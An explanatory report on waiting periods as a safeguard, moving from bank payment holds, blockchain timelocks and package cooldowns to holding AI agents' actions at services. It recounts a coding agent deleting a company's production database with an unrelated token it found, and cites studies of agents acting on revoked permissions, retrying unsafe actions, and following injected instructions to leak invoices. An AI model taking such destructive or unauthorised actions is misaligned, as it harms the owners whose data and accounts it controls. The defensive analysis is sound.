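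Honest customers have complained, and one newspaper reader asked banks to exempt transfers to a customer's own accounts at other banks. Ong-Ang and Chew (2025), in *Joint Association Of Banks In Singapore- Monetary Authority Of Singapore Response*, replied that some scammers move money between a victim's own accounts before taking it, and that a bank cannot check who owns an account at another bank. In MAS's *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On The Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong acknowledged that a "substantial number" of the transactions banks flag are legitimate, but gave no figure.

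The evidence of benefit is encouraging but hard to interpret. Scam victims lost about S$410.6 million between January and June 2026, 17.9% less than a year earlier, according to the Singapore Police Force. But losses had started to fall before the 24-hour hold began, and the police credit many measures, including the disruption of 52,200 malicious websites. ABS reported that the major banks' security measures had together averted S$78 million in losses in the first seven months of 2025, which was also before the hold began.

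Scammers can also get around the wait. It applies only to digital payments, and the Singapore Police Force reports that scammers posing as officials still have victims deposit cash at machines or hand over cash and valuables in person. The 24-hour hold also covers only personal accounts. Losses from business email compromise, in which criminals pose as suppliers or colleagues, nearly tripled to S$57.3 million in the first half of 2026. The contrast with personal accounts is weak evidence that the hold works, because there were only 262 business cases and criminals target businesses in different ways.

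### Delays on blockchains

A blockchain is a shared public ledger on which completed transactions usually can't be reversed, so many of the programs that hold money on blockchains rely on delays. In some projects, holders of the project's tokens vote on changes to its program, and a "timelock" delays each approved change, often by two days. Users who distrust the change can withdraw their money before it takes effect.

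Beanstalk, a digital-currency project on the Ethereum blockchain, had a one-day delay that did not prevent a theft in April 2022. Anyone with enough voting power could submit a proposal, and an emergency rule let the project carry out a proposal after 24 hours if it had two-thirds of the votes. On 16 April, the attacker submitted proposals, including one for a donation to Ukraine, and nobody stopped them during the day they were public.

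On 17 April, the attacker borrowed about $1 billion through a flash loan, which the borrower must repay within the same transaction. The money gave the attacker the necessary two-thirds of the votes. The attacker then approved the malicious proposal, took the project's funds and repaid the loan. Beanstalk lost about $182 million, of which the attacker kept less than half.

Nobody was watching during the delay, and it was also in the wrong place. It ran between the proposal and the vote, when the proposal had little support and was easy to ignore. The vote and the theft then happened in a single transaction, so nobody had time to react to the suspicious part. A further delay between the vote and its execution would have given users a much clearer warning.

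Delays can also hold up repairs. In September 2021, a faulty update to Compound, a lending program on Ethereum, started giving some users far too many of the project's tokens. The developers soon understood the problem, but any change had to go through a governance process lasting about a week, which left tens of millions of dollars' worth of tokens at risk. A service that makes every change wait needs an exception for emergencies, but Beanstalk's attacker used such an exception.

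Optimistic rollups use a longer delay. These networks make transactions cheaper by processing them away from the main blockchain and then posting the results to it. The main blockchain accepts a result unless somebody proves it wrong during a challenge period of roughly seven days. Users who withdraw money through the standard route must wait for the period to end, although many pay a middleman to advance them the money.

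The design needs only one honest party, not a majority, to recalculate the results and get a challenge onto the main blockchain in time. If everyone assumes that someone else is checking, a false result can become final after seven days without a challenge. A low number of successful challenges is therefore as hard to interpret as ICANN's low number of complaints.

### Waiting before installing new software

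Programmers build most software from packages of code that other people publish and update. An attacker who takes over a package author's account can publish a malicious version, and thousands of projects may install it automatically within hours. One defence is to refuse any version until it has been public for some time. This practice spread in 2025 and 2026. The JavaScript installation tool pnpm added a setting for it in September 2025, and similar tools followed.

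The wait gives security companies time to scan new releases and the sites that distribute packages time to remove the bad ones. In *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*, William Woodruff (2025) looked at ten prominent attacks and estimated how long each malicious release had been available. In eight of them, it was less than a week, and often less than a day, so a seven-day wait would have protected users from those eight. A 14-day wait would have protected them from nine.

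The exception was the backdoor in xz, a compression tool used in many Linux systems. The malicious release came out in February 2024 and went undetected for about five weeks, until Andres Freund, a programmer at Microsoft, found it while investigating why remote logins had become about half a second slower. Scanners had missed it because the attacker had spent years gaining the project's trust and had hidden the code carefully.

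An earlier study, *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (Ohm et al., 2020), found much slower detection. It examined 174 malicious packages from real attacks, which had been available for an average of 209 days before anyone publicly reported them. A two-week wait would not have stopped a package that went unreported for that long.

The two results are compatible. Many of the packages in the older study had names similar to those of popular packages, so that people would install them by making a typing mistake. Such packages may have few users and attract little attention. Woodruff chose attacks that had become well known, mostly on popular, closely watched packages, and by 2025 automatic scanning was also more common. A few packages that survive for years can also raise an average considerably. Neither study can include malicious releases that nobody has found, so both probably underestimate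 how long detection takes.

The main drawback is that waiting also delays security fixes, so Dependabot, a tool that proposes package updates, exempts security updates from its waiting period. Scanners examine releases without installing them in anyone's product, which weakens the common objection that nobody will discover malicious releases if everybody waits. The objection is stronger for attacks like the one on xz, which was discovered only because somebody was running the software.

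### Who gets the warning

A notice is useful only if it reaches someone who can recognise the problem. When someone asks to change a customer's phone number or email address, Singapore's banks send the notice to the existing one under the MAS and ABS measures, much as happens under ICANN's new rules. But when a bank holds a payment for 24 hours, it notifies the customer through the channel used to make the payment, according to the ABS guidance. This works for a deceived customer using their own app, but if a thief is logged in, the thief sees the warning and the customer may not.

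Outside warnings can reach people whom scammers have already convinced. In three operations in the first half of 2026, Singapore's police and partner banks sent over 11,700 text messages to more than 9,180 victims. The Singapore Police Force estimates that this averted over S$99.5 million in potential losses. A later operation, in September and October, sent more than 27,000 alerts to over 15,000 customers. AsiaOne's *Over 900 scam attempts disrupted by police, banks* (2026) reports that it prevented losses of more than S$35 million. Both figures are estimates of what people would otherwise have lost, and they measure the effect of warnings rather than of waiting. But they are better evidence than the fall in national losses, because the police can link them to particular victims.

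Some victims remain under a scammer's influence even after the police have spoken to them. Between July 2025 and June 2026, the police issued 18 orders restricting the bank accounts of such people. A right to cancel is useless to these victims, so somebody else has to be able to stop the payment. Singapore's state pension fund has taken a milder approach. Members can name up to two trusted people to receive copies of notices about important transactions, but the member still controls the fund's new switch for blocking withdrawals.

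Waiting periods thus had the best prospects when someone was watching who could cancel the action and did not depend on the attacker for the warning. The owner of a stolen phone notices that it is missing whatever the thief does to the settings, and a package scanner does not rely on the attacker's account for information. Beanstalk's users could also read the malicious proposal without the attacker's permission, but nobody was responsible for reading it.

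## How would a waiting period for an AI agent's actions work?

On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database, an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms. The deletion took about nine seconds. Railway, which hosted the database, already held deletions for 48 hours when customers requested them on its website. But the agent used Railway's API, the interface through which software gives a service instructions, and Railway carried out API deletions immediately.

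A waiting period for agents would extend the rule Railway had on its website to every route a request could take. The service holding the account would record the agent's request, notify the owner through a separate channel and hold the request for a fixed time. If nobody objected, the service would check that the request was still valid and then carry it out.

### What happened at PocketOS

The fullest account comes from PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was working on a test copy of the system when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database's files, using a token it had found in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane did not know it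 could also delete volumes.

Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab agreed that the token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Crane, of PocketOS, complained that every Railway token was all-powerful, while Abdelwahab wrote that narrower tokens existed but that Railway had not made the right choice obvious. The narrower tokens he lists for a customer's own scripts limit which projects a token can reach but not what it can do there, so a token for managing the live system's domains could probably still have deleted the live database.

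The deletion also removed the backups stored in the same volume, and the newest copy PocketOS could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental companies had customers at their counters but no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping them reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

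Railway eventually recovered the data because it kept separate disaster backups at another site. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reported that both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, confirmed the recovery, which took about 30 minutes once the two men were in touch. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, then announced that volume deletions requested through the API would also wait 48 hours.

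That wait would almost certainly have been enough for PocketOS, since Crane publicly alerted Cooper within ten minutes of the deletion. But a missing database is hard to overlook. The notice matters much more when an agent changes a domain's contact address, because the owner could easily miss the change.

### A worked example

Suppose a small architecture firm tells its agent to move all its domains to one registrar. The firm's main domain, which it uses for its website and email, is at registrar A. On Monday morning, the agent asks registrar A to replace the founder's email address with a shared office email address. It plans to transfer the domain to registrar B afterwards.

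Registrar A receives the same requests whether this is what the firm wants, the agent has misunderstood its task, or the agent is following a prompt injection. A prompt injection is text that an attacker places where the agent will read it, to make the agent follow the attacker's instructions.

With a delay before effect of three days (a length chosen only for illustration), the email change would go like this:

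1. The agent requests the change, using the credential that the firm gave it.
2. Registrar A classifies the request. Whoever controls the registrant's email address can approve later steps, so this change is one that has to wait.
3. The registrar marks the request as pending. The founder's address stays on record, and the agent receives a request number and the time when the change is due, 9 a.m. on Thursday.
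4. The registrar sends a notice to the founder's phone, using a number that was on file before the request. The notice describes the change in plain words and explains how to stop it.
5. The founder can object until the deadline. If the founder objects, the registrar cancels the request and informs the agent. Silence lets the request continue.
6. On Thursday at 9 a.m., the registrar checks that the agent still has permission and that nothing relevant has changed.
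7. If the request passes, the registrar changes the address and records the result.

As with a held payment, the reply in step 3 must make clear that the request has not failed. Otherwise the agent may look for another way to do the task, as the agent at PocketOS did when its credential did not work. If the agent repeats the request, the registrar should return the original number and deadline instead of opening a second request.

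A system that holds an agent's actions does not have to treat silence as consent. *Right to History* (2026) describes a design for software that supervises agents and holds certain actions until a person responds. An operator can set a time limit after which the software treats no answer as a rejection. This is an approval rule, not a waiting period, and it means a legitimate request cannot go through while the owner is on holiday.

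### Holding the change or holding the transfer

Under the procedure above, the firm waits twice. The email address changes on Thursday, the agent then requests the transfer, and registrar A holds that request for another three days. The two waits add six days to the time a transfer normally takes.

If the lock came after the change, registrar A would replace the email address on Monday and refuse to transfer the domain until Thursday. The founder would get the same notice, and the registrar would restore the old address if the founder objected. The firm would have its new address immediately and would lose three days instead of six.

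If registrar A starts sending password resets to the new address on Monday, an intruder who chose that address could take over the whole account before the lock ends, then cancel any objection. The registrar should therefore keep sending security messages to the old address during the lock and keep accepting objections from it. The new address could receive ordinary mail such as invoices.

Which kind of wait is better depends on what the service could still repair afterwards.

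| Action | Better kind of wait | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the registrant's email address | Lock after change | Registrar A can restore the old address while it still manages the domain |
| Transferring the domain to registrar B | Delay before effect | Registrar A cannot reverse a completed transfer by itself |
| Deleting a database | Delay before the data is erased | The service can hide the data immediately, but must be able to bring it back |
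| Sending a confidential file to an outsider | Delay before effect | The recipient can keep a copy |
| Pointing the firm's website at another server | Delay before effect if customers log in or pay there | Registrar A can restore the setting, but not the passwords that visitors have typed into a fake site |

The website case is the easiest to misjudge because the registrar's record looks reversible. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends judging an action's reversibility by its consequences, not by the command. Cancelling an agent's instruction, for example, does not remove data that someone has already copied.

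### Which requests have to wait

A registrar also has to consider what an action makes possible. If registrar A classified each request separately, it might allow the email change as trivial, then allow the transfer because the approval came from the new address on record.

The service should apply the same classification to every route into the account. Abdelwahab's *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway* describes the deletion process that customers used on the website. Only an administrator could request a destructive change, and if the account had a second login check, the administrator had to pass it. Railway then marked the volume for deletion, emailed the administrators and waited 48 hours for someone to cancel. If the process failed partway, the software returned the volume to its normal state.

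This is a careful design, but the code in the post sometimes skips the delay. The software deletes the volume immediately if a request lacks the setting that turns on the delay, or lacks the details of the user and the change. The agent at PocketOS bypassed the delay in a different way, through an old API command that engineers had never connected to it. In both cases, the delay applied only if something switched it on. It would be safer for every deletion to wait unless a specific rule exempted it.

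Whether a request has to wait should depend on the kind of action, not on whether an agent made the request. Railway's API treated the agent's request like one from any other program, and PocketOS had not created the token for use by an agent. A wait that applied only to credentials labelled as an agent's would not have delayed this deletion. Labels could still be useful, such as for sending the owner a more detailed notice.

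### The record, and an objection that works

The registrar needs its own record of what the agent requested, so that three days later neither the registrar nor the founder has to rely on the agent's memory.

| What the registrar records | In the example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Request number | 4071 | Lets anyone refer to the request without access to the agent |
| Exact action | Replace the founder's address with the office address on one named domain | Prevents the registrar from completing anything broader |
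| Requester | The agent's credential and the person who issued it | Lets the registrar check later that both still have authority |
| Relevant facts at the time | Current owner, old address, no open dispute | Gives the final check something to compare |
| Deadline | Thursday, 9 a.m. | Tells everyone how long an objection can still work |
| Who may cancel | The founder and the office manager | Keeps a stranger, or the wrong program, from cancelling |
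| Notices and replies | Text message sent Monday at 9:01 a.m. | Provides evidence if someone later disputes the change |

*When Agents Act Unwatched* likewise starts from a number that identifies the action, and says the organisation should state who reviews an objection and what evidence it keeps. It also recommends opening the procedure to people who did not hire the agent. For instance, the architecture firm's web designer may be the first to realise that a transfer would break the site. The designer should be able to report this to registrar A, even if only the founder and the office manager can cancel the transfer.

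Recording an objection does not guarantee that the action stops. *Nexus* (2026), which presents a system for running agents' tasks on different machines, tested this with 24 runs of a twelve-stage task, cancelling each after the third stage. In 12 runs, the program checked for a cancellation before every stage and always stopped in time. In the other 12, it did not check, and it completed all twelve stages even though the system's records listed the task as cancelled.

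*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) found the same problem just before an action takes effect. In both tests that relied on cancellation alone, the action went through even though the worker program acknowledged the cancellation. In all four tests with a barrier at the receiving service, the service rejected the action. These are small, constructed tests, but they indicate that registrar A has to check for an objection when it changes the record and cannot assume that a cancellation message has reached every program involved.

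An objection can also arrive before the deadline and still be too late. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) works through an example on a blockchain, where time is counted in blocks. An agent requests a $50,000 trade that cannot happen until 64 blocks later, and a withdrawal of the agent's permission takes about 20 blocks to become final. If the owner withdraws permission at block 5, the withdrawal is final at block 25 and stops the trade. If the owner withdraws it at block 50, the withdrawal is not final until block 70, after the trade could already have gone through. The owner therefore has only about 44 of the 64 blocks in which to object.

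A registrar that keeps requests and objections in one database has almost no lag between receiving an objection and recording it. But if its telephone staff take four hours to enter an objection, a founder who calls at 8 a.m. on Thursday would still lose the domain's old address when the change takes effect at 9. The registrar should either announce an earlier deadline for objections or pause the request as soon as the call comes in.

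### Why check again at the end?

Between Monday and Thursday, the founder may withdraw the agent's access after noticing some other mistake, the firm may sell the domain, or a former partner may start a dispute over it. None of these events is an objection to request 4071, and the people involved may not know the request exists. If the registrar relies on Monday's check, the change still goes through on Thursday.

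Railway's simplified code checks the requester's authority at the start but not again after the 48 hours. If an administrator requested a deletion and was dismissed for misconduct the same day, the deletion could still take effect two days later unless a colleague cancelled it. *Right to History* handles this better. When a person approves a held action, the software submits the action again from the beginning, because the agent's permissions may have changed during the hold.

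Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, works out what such a check should cover. Immediately before an action takes effect, the service must find one permission that meets five conditions:

- the permission is still in force;
- the facts it depended on are still true;
- every step that had to come first is complete;
- the action is exactly the one that the permission covers;
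- the task or route that led to the request is still valid.

The five conditions must all hold for the same permission. Suppose the founder approves the transfer on Monday. On Tuesday, a colleague corrects the domain's record, and the founder approves the transfer again based on the corrected record, but then withdraws that second approval. A program that checks the conditions separately could allow the transfer because Monday's approval is still in force and the facts attached to Tuesday's approval are up to date. But Monday's approval was based on the old record and Tuesday's was withdrawn, so the founder has no approval in force for a transfer of the domain as it now stands.

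The service also has to check and act in one indivisible operation, because the founder could otherwise withdraw permission between the two. Santos-Grueiro tested several defences on three small systems, with twelve authorised and twelve unauthorised cases for each defence. A simpler check just before the action let through nine of the twelve unauthorised actions, partly because it covered fewer conditions and partly because some changes came after it. A full check in the same operation as the action stopped all twelve and allowed every authorised action.

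Santos-Grueiro tested whether agents notice when they no longer have permission to act, using five models on 18 tasks and changing a permission or a relevant fact partway through. The instructions told the agents to act only while their approval and its conditions still held. The table shows in how many runs the agent completed the task with an action that was no longer authorised, on a service that did not check authorisation.

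| Model | No signal of the change | Agent received a notice | Agent could look up the status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider refused some of the requests. The first column makes the agents look worse than they were, since in many of those runs they had no way to find out about the change. But the same thing could easily happen at registrar A if a founder withdraws permission by phone and never tells the agent. The notices worked very well for the three stronger models, so the registrar should notify the agent as well as the owner. Letting the agents look up the status helped much less, because most of the models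 often did not check it.

A refusal at the end need not ruin the agent's task. In a separate test, agents repaired software and then tried to publish it after the owner had secretly withdrawn permission. The three stronger models published it in all 12 runs without a permission check and in none of the 12 runs with one. In 11 of the runs with the check, they published to a test site instead, which their instructions separately permitted. The checking software typically added less than a thousandth of a second to an operation that took about a twentieth of a second, a negligible delay compared with a three-day wait.

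Products already on the market have had these faults. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 published security advisories for three agent products. In 12, the product executed something the user's approval did not cover, such as a command with hidden arguments. In the other five, an approval remained valid after a change that should have ended it, such as someone rewriting an approved script before it ran. The advisories support recording the exact action and comparing it again at the end of the waiting period, although 13 of the 17 concern a single product and so do not indicate how common these faults are.

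### Which changes should stop the request?

A final check can also be too strict. If an employee corrects the firm's postal address on Tuesday, the domain's record has changed since Monday, but not in a way that affects the agent's request. Zheng, Long and colleagues measured this problem on a working database in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026). They tested sixteen kinds of operation, such as deleting files and granting access, and altered the data just before each action took effect. Some alterations made the action unsafe and others were harmless.

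With no check, 45.5% of all the test actions were unsafe. Three kinds of check each eliminated the unsafe actions, but they differed in how many actions they blocked after harmless changes. A check for any change in the system blocked all of these actions. A check that compared version numbers, which go up whenever someone edits the record, blocked 80% of them. A check of only the conditions that made the action safe, for example that nobody had revoked the approval, blocked none.

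The 80% reflects the mix of changes the researchers built into the test, and a registrar's figure could be much lower or higher. A more important limitation is that the third check covers only the conditions somebody thought to list. Zheng and colleagues added five dangers that were not on the list, such as an approval that had expired or a file that another job had started to use. The third check missed all five. The version check caught three, because those three changed the record itself.

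Registrar A could combine the two. It could refuse the request if a listed condition no longer held, for example because the agent had lost its permission or a dispute had arisen. If the record had changed in some other way, it could send the founder a new notice and wait another day. The postal correction would delay the firm by a day instead of forcing the agent to start again, and a person would at least be alerted to an unforeseen danger.

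The registrar must also make its own note of what the record contained on Monday. Zheng and colleagues found no unsafe actions when the system stored the version number itself. When they relied on the number the model supplied, 4.9% of actions were unsafe, because some models wrote down a wrong number that happened to match the altered record.

How the service explains a refusal affects what the agent does next. Agents retried the unsafe action in 48.2% of cases when they were told only that the version had changed and were shown a possibly outdated copy of the data. They retried it in 1.6% of cases when the message included the failed condition and its current value. The agents tested were small, openly available models, and stronger ones would probably retry less. The registrar would have to refuse every repeated attempt regardless, but a clear explanation is easy to provide and would reduce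 the number of attempts.

### Telling the agent how long it can undo something

A waiting period is more useful if the service reports it to the agent's software. *NaSh* (Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues, 2025), which describes a computer shell that takes instructions in ordinary language, suggests that services return an "undo context" with every response. It would contain the time limit for reversing the action, any other restrictions, and the information needed to start the reversal. Each service's programmers would write an undo routine for each action that allows one. Some services might reverse an action but not refund the payment, and others might offer no undo.

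The proposal also covers services that call other services. Suppose the architecture firm's agent uses a domain-management company, which instructs registrar A and a separate email host. Registrar A can reverse its part for three days, but the email host keeps the old mailboxes for only 24 hours. The management company would report the earlier deadline, 24 hours, to the agent. The agent's software could then show the founder a single deadline for reversing the entire job.

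The earliest deadline is the right one for restoring everything together, but it could mislead a founder who only wants the domain's old address back. After 24 hours the mailboxes are gone, but registrar A can still restore the address for two more days. Passing on the separate deadlines along with the combined one would be better.

Gyawali and colleagues proposed this as future research and did not build it. Registrar A could support it with little extra work, since the record of request 4071 already contains the deadline and the ways to cancel. But an undo context goes to the agent, and a mistaken or hijacked agent may never show it to anyone, so it can supplement the notice to the founder's phone but can't replace it.

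### Where the timer should run

Companies that make agents could build the waiting period into their own software so that thousands of services wouldn't have to, but the PocketOS case illustrates why this would not be enough. According to Crane, both Cursor's built-in instructions and PocketOS's project rules prohibited destructive steps that the user had not requested, and the agent took one anyway. A timer in Cursor's software would have been harder to ignore than written instructions. But the agent had found a token and sent its command straight to Railway, so a timer that covered only Cursor's usual deletion tools would not have delayed it. Crane concluded that the controls have to be in the service that receives the command.

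Software that runs agents may also act on an approval that no longer holds. Santos-Grueiro found that LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building agents, carried out approved actions without rechecking the approval. In one set of tests, the owner changed the approval or the underlying facts while an action was waiting, and LangChain still made all 28 changes, which were no longer authorized. The model could not prevent this because LangChain did not call it between the owner's decision and the action.

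A timer at registrar A avoids these problems, since the domain cannot leave without the registrar's involvement. It works whichever agent the firm uses, and it keeps running if the agent crashes or the firm replaces it. It also applies to a thief who has copied the credential and uses no agent.

The agent's software has the owner's instructions, but the service does not. In *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, Luitel (2026) describes someone who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it, and the shop sees only a valid credential. Luitel suggests that the agent's provider turn the instruction into a signed record of what the agent may do, which the shop would check before the sale. If registrar A received a record like this, it could reject the transfer on Monday instead of relying on the founder to object by Thursday. The two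 measures complement each other, but only the registrar's waiting period still works when the agent's provider has made the mistake.

### Who could make services wait?

ICANN's contracts let it impose a waiting period on every registrar it accredits. ICANN also limits when registrars can refuse transfers, so registrar A probably could not introduce a long wait for agents' transfers unless ICANN changed its policy.

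Financial regulators such as the FCA and MAS have similar power over banks. It is harder to identify anyone with that kind of power over hosting companies, email providers and most other services that agents use.

A US bill could eventually create such a body. The Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) announced the AI AGENT Act on 21 July. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the bill would have the Federal Trade Commission set standard terms for delegating authority to agents and access rules for particular sectors. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would identify or develop standards for giving and revoking an agent's permission. A waiting period would fit in either the standard terms or the access rules.

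The bill's approach has two drawbacks for this purpose. Another law firm, DLA Piper (2026), explains that the framework's duty to give agents access applies to platforms with at least 50 million US customers, which would leave out many of the smaller companies that host businesses' data. The platforms it covers would also have to let agents act in a "fair, nondiscriminatory, and functionally equivalent manner". A platform that made only agents wait might violate this requirement. Making everyone wait for the same action would be less likely to violate it, which is another reason to base the wait on the action.

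NIST's work on agents is narrower. Luitel reports that NIST's February 2026 draft paper on agents' identity and permissions starts with agents inside an organisation and leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later. The architecture firm's agent, which approaches registrar A from outside, is the kind of case NIST has postponed.

Payment standards are further along. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, AP2, records what a user authorised an agent to buy but, as Luitel points out, does not determine who bears the loss from a mistaken purchase. Google has donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards and is now writing specifications for purchases by agents. A new version of AP2 supports purchases with no human present, such as an agent buying concert tickets the moment they go on sale (Nawrocki 2026). A waiting period would defeat the purpose of buying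 that quickly, so any payment standard with a wait would need to exempt such purchases.

A technical standard binds only the companies that adopt it. But members from Mastercard and Visa chair the FIDO group responsible for payments, and card networks set rules for the banks and shops that handle their cards. If both networks required a waiting period in those rules, it could spread almost as widely in card payments as ICANN's lock did among registrars.

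None of these proposals would have required Railway to delay deletions made through its API. Railway added the delay within days of Crane's post, which had more than 6.8 million views by the time Leib reported on it. A hosting company whose customers lose their data less publicly would be under much less pressure to do the same.

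## How long should the wait be when agents act at machine speed?

The right length depends on how quickly the owner is likely to notice a bad request, not on how quickly the agent can make one. In the illustrative model below, the best wait is about three days if owners take two days on average to notice, and under six hours if they take one hour. An agent's speed still matters because it can send one person far more notices than anyone will read. A service that holds agents' requests therefore also has to limit how often it notifies the owner.

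### A simple model

The three-day wait at registrar A was arbitrary. The numbers in this model are invented too, but they help show what the length of the wait depends on.

Suppose that a share p of requests is illegitimate, because of a mistake or an attack, and that each of these costs the owner L if the service completes it. The owner notices an illegitimate request with probability a. Owners who notice take a random time to do so, averaging 1/λ days. (The model uses an exponential distribution, in which an owner who has not noticed yet has the same chance of noticing on each further day.) Each day of waiting costs c for every legitimate request. With a wait of w days, the expected cost per request is:

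pL[1 − a(1 − e^(−λw))] + (1 − p)cw

The first part is the expected loss from bad requests that nobody stops in time, and the second is the cost of delaying good ones. A longer wait reduces the first and increases the second. The best wait, w*, is the point at which a little more time would cost honest customers exactly as much as it saved:

w* = (1/λ) ln(aλpL / ((1 − p)c))

If this comes out negative, the service should not wait at all.

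Suppose one request in 1,000 is illegitimate, completing an illegitimate request costs $50,000, and waiting costs $5 a day. Without a wait, the expected cost is $50 per request.

| Owners who notice | Average time to notice | Best wait | Expected cost per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2 days | 3.2 days | $26 |
| Half | 2 days | 1.8 days | $44 |
| A fifth | 2 days | About 3 minutes | $50 |
| All | 1 hour | 5.5 hours | $1.35 |
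| Half | 1 hour | 4.8 hours | $26 |

Better notifications can replace a longer wait. If every owner notices a bad request after two days on average, the best wait is 3.2 days and stops about 80% of bad requests. If they notice after an hour on average, a 5.5-hour wait is enough to stop more than 99%. A registrar might gain more by switching from email to text messages than by doubling its waiting period.

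The best wait is shorter when fewer owners notice bad requests, but only because waiting then stops fewer of them. Each extra day still delays honest customers. For the same reason, a very long wait is not justified when owners are very slow to notice. With these costs, the best wait never exceeds about 3.7 days, and it falls to zero once the average time to notice passes ten days.

In this model, a 60-day wait could be the best choice only if it cost honest customers about 31 cents a day or less. A cost that low is plausible for the domain lock, which costs most owners nothing.

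The model assumes that a bad request does no harm until the wait ends, which is untrue when the lock starts after the change. It also assumes that each day of delay is equally burdensome, that objections always work and that owners never cancel a good request by mistake. It leaves out attackers who give up because of the wait. Most of the inputs are unknown, since the detection times measured for malicious software packages are a poor guide to how quickly a small firm reads its messages.

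### An hour or a year

Two blockchain proposals set very different waiting periods, mainly because they rely on different observers. *AGNT2* (2026), which describes a blockchain network for AI agents, allows one hour to challenge a false result. The programs that check results need up to five minutes to fetch the data, less than a minute each to recompute the result and prepare a challenge, and less than five minutes to submit it. These steps take less than 12 minutes in total, and the hour allows at least five times that long in case of outages.

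*Protecting Quantum Procrastinators with Signature Lifting* (2023) proposes a one-year wait for certain cryptocurrency payments that a thief with a quantum computer might try to make. The coin's owner has to notice a fraudulent payment, but may not look at the account for months and may then need time to raise money for a challenge. A year is tolerable because owners who can spend their coins in an ordinary way do not have to wait.

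Registrar A's customers are more like the coin owners than the checking programs, because the registrar can notify them of a request within a minute but cannot make them read the message.

### What happens when the requests keep coming

The model also treats the owner's chance of noticing as fixed, though in practice it probably falls as the number of requests rises. The best evidence comes from coding agents, which often stop to ask permission before they run a command.

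Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of the agent's requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness. But Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to use the agent and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

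The testers were not working on their own systems and may have cared less about damage. Anthropic was also promoting an automated alternative. Still, people seem to behave similarly in real work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, the figure was 61%. These developers gave the agent's actions less attention than its code, so general carelessness does not explain their approvals.

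Knowing about the danger did not make developers review more closely either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. Heavy users may hear about more problems and also approve more requests, but most of the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents. Developers who gave their agents more freedom, and so had more to check, also tended to review requests less closely.

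*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by agents. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. These changes followed each reviewer's experience rather than the date, though better code from the agents could explain some of them. In the same projects, the approval rate for code written by people fell.

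Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval.

These studies all concern approval requests, where the agent stops until someone answers. A notice about a pending action might work better, because the owner can read it at a convenient time, or worse, because ignoring it takes no effort and has the same effect as approving. In the model, when owners take two days on average to notice, the best wait is zero if fewer than about 20% of them notice at all. The testers' refusal rate was below that threshold even at the start of a session.

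Sending more actions to a reviewer can make a system less safe. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews and then becomes steadily less reliable. When the system sent every action for review, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent only the 64% that looked riskiest. An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among 50 harmless ones. This worked 40% of the time against a system that sent most routine actions for review, but never against one that sent about a quarter of them.

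Turan assumed the reviewer's decline instead of measuring it, so the exact percentages mean little. But Anthropic's experiment found a similar decline in real people, which makes the general conclusion plausible.

### Small steps that add up

An owner who reads every notice can still miss the danger if each one describes only one step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor, and the request looks fine because the recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary.

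Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject such requests, using one of four screens.

| What the volunteer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
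| The same facts, with the combined result in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last improvement, from 32.5% to 24.2%, could be chance, because only 20 people used each screen. Stating the combined result did not help when the danger depended on a chain of earlier steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 such requests with each of the last two screens.

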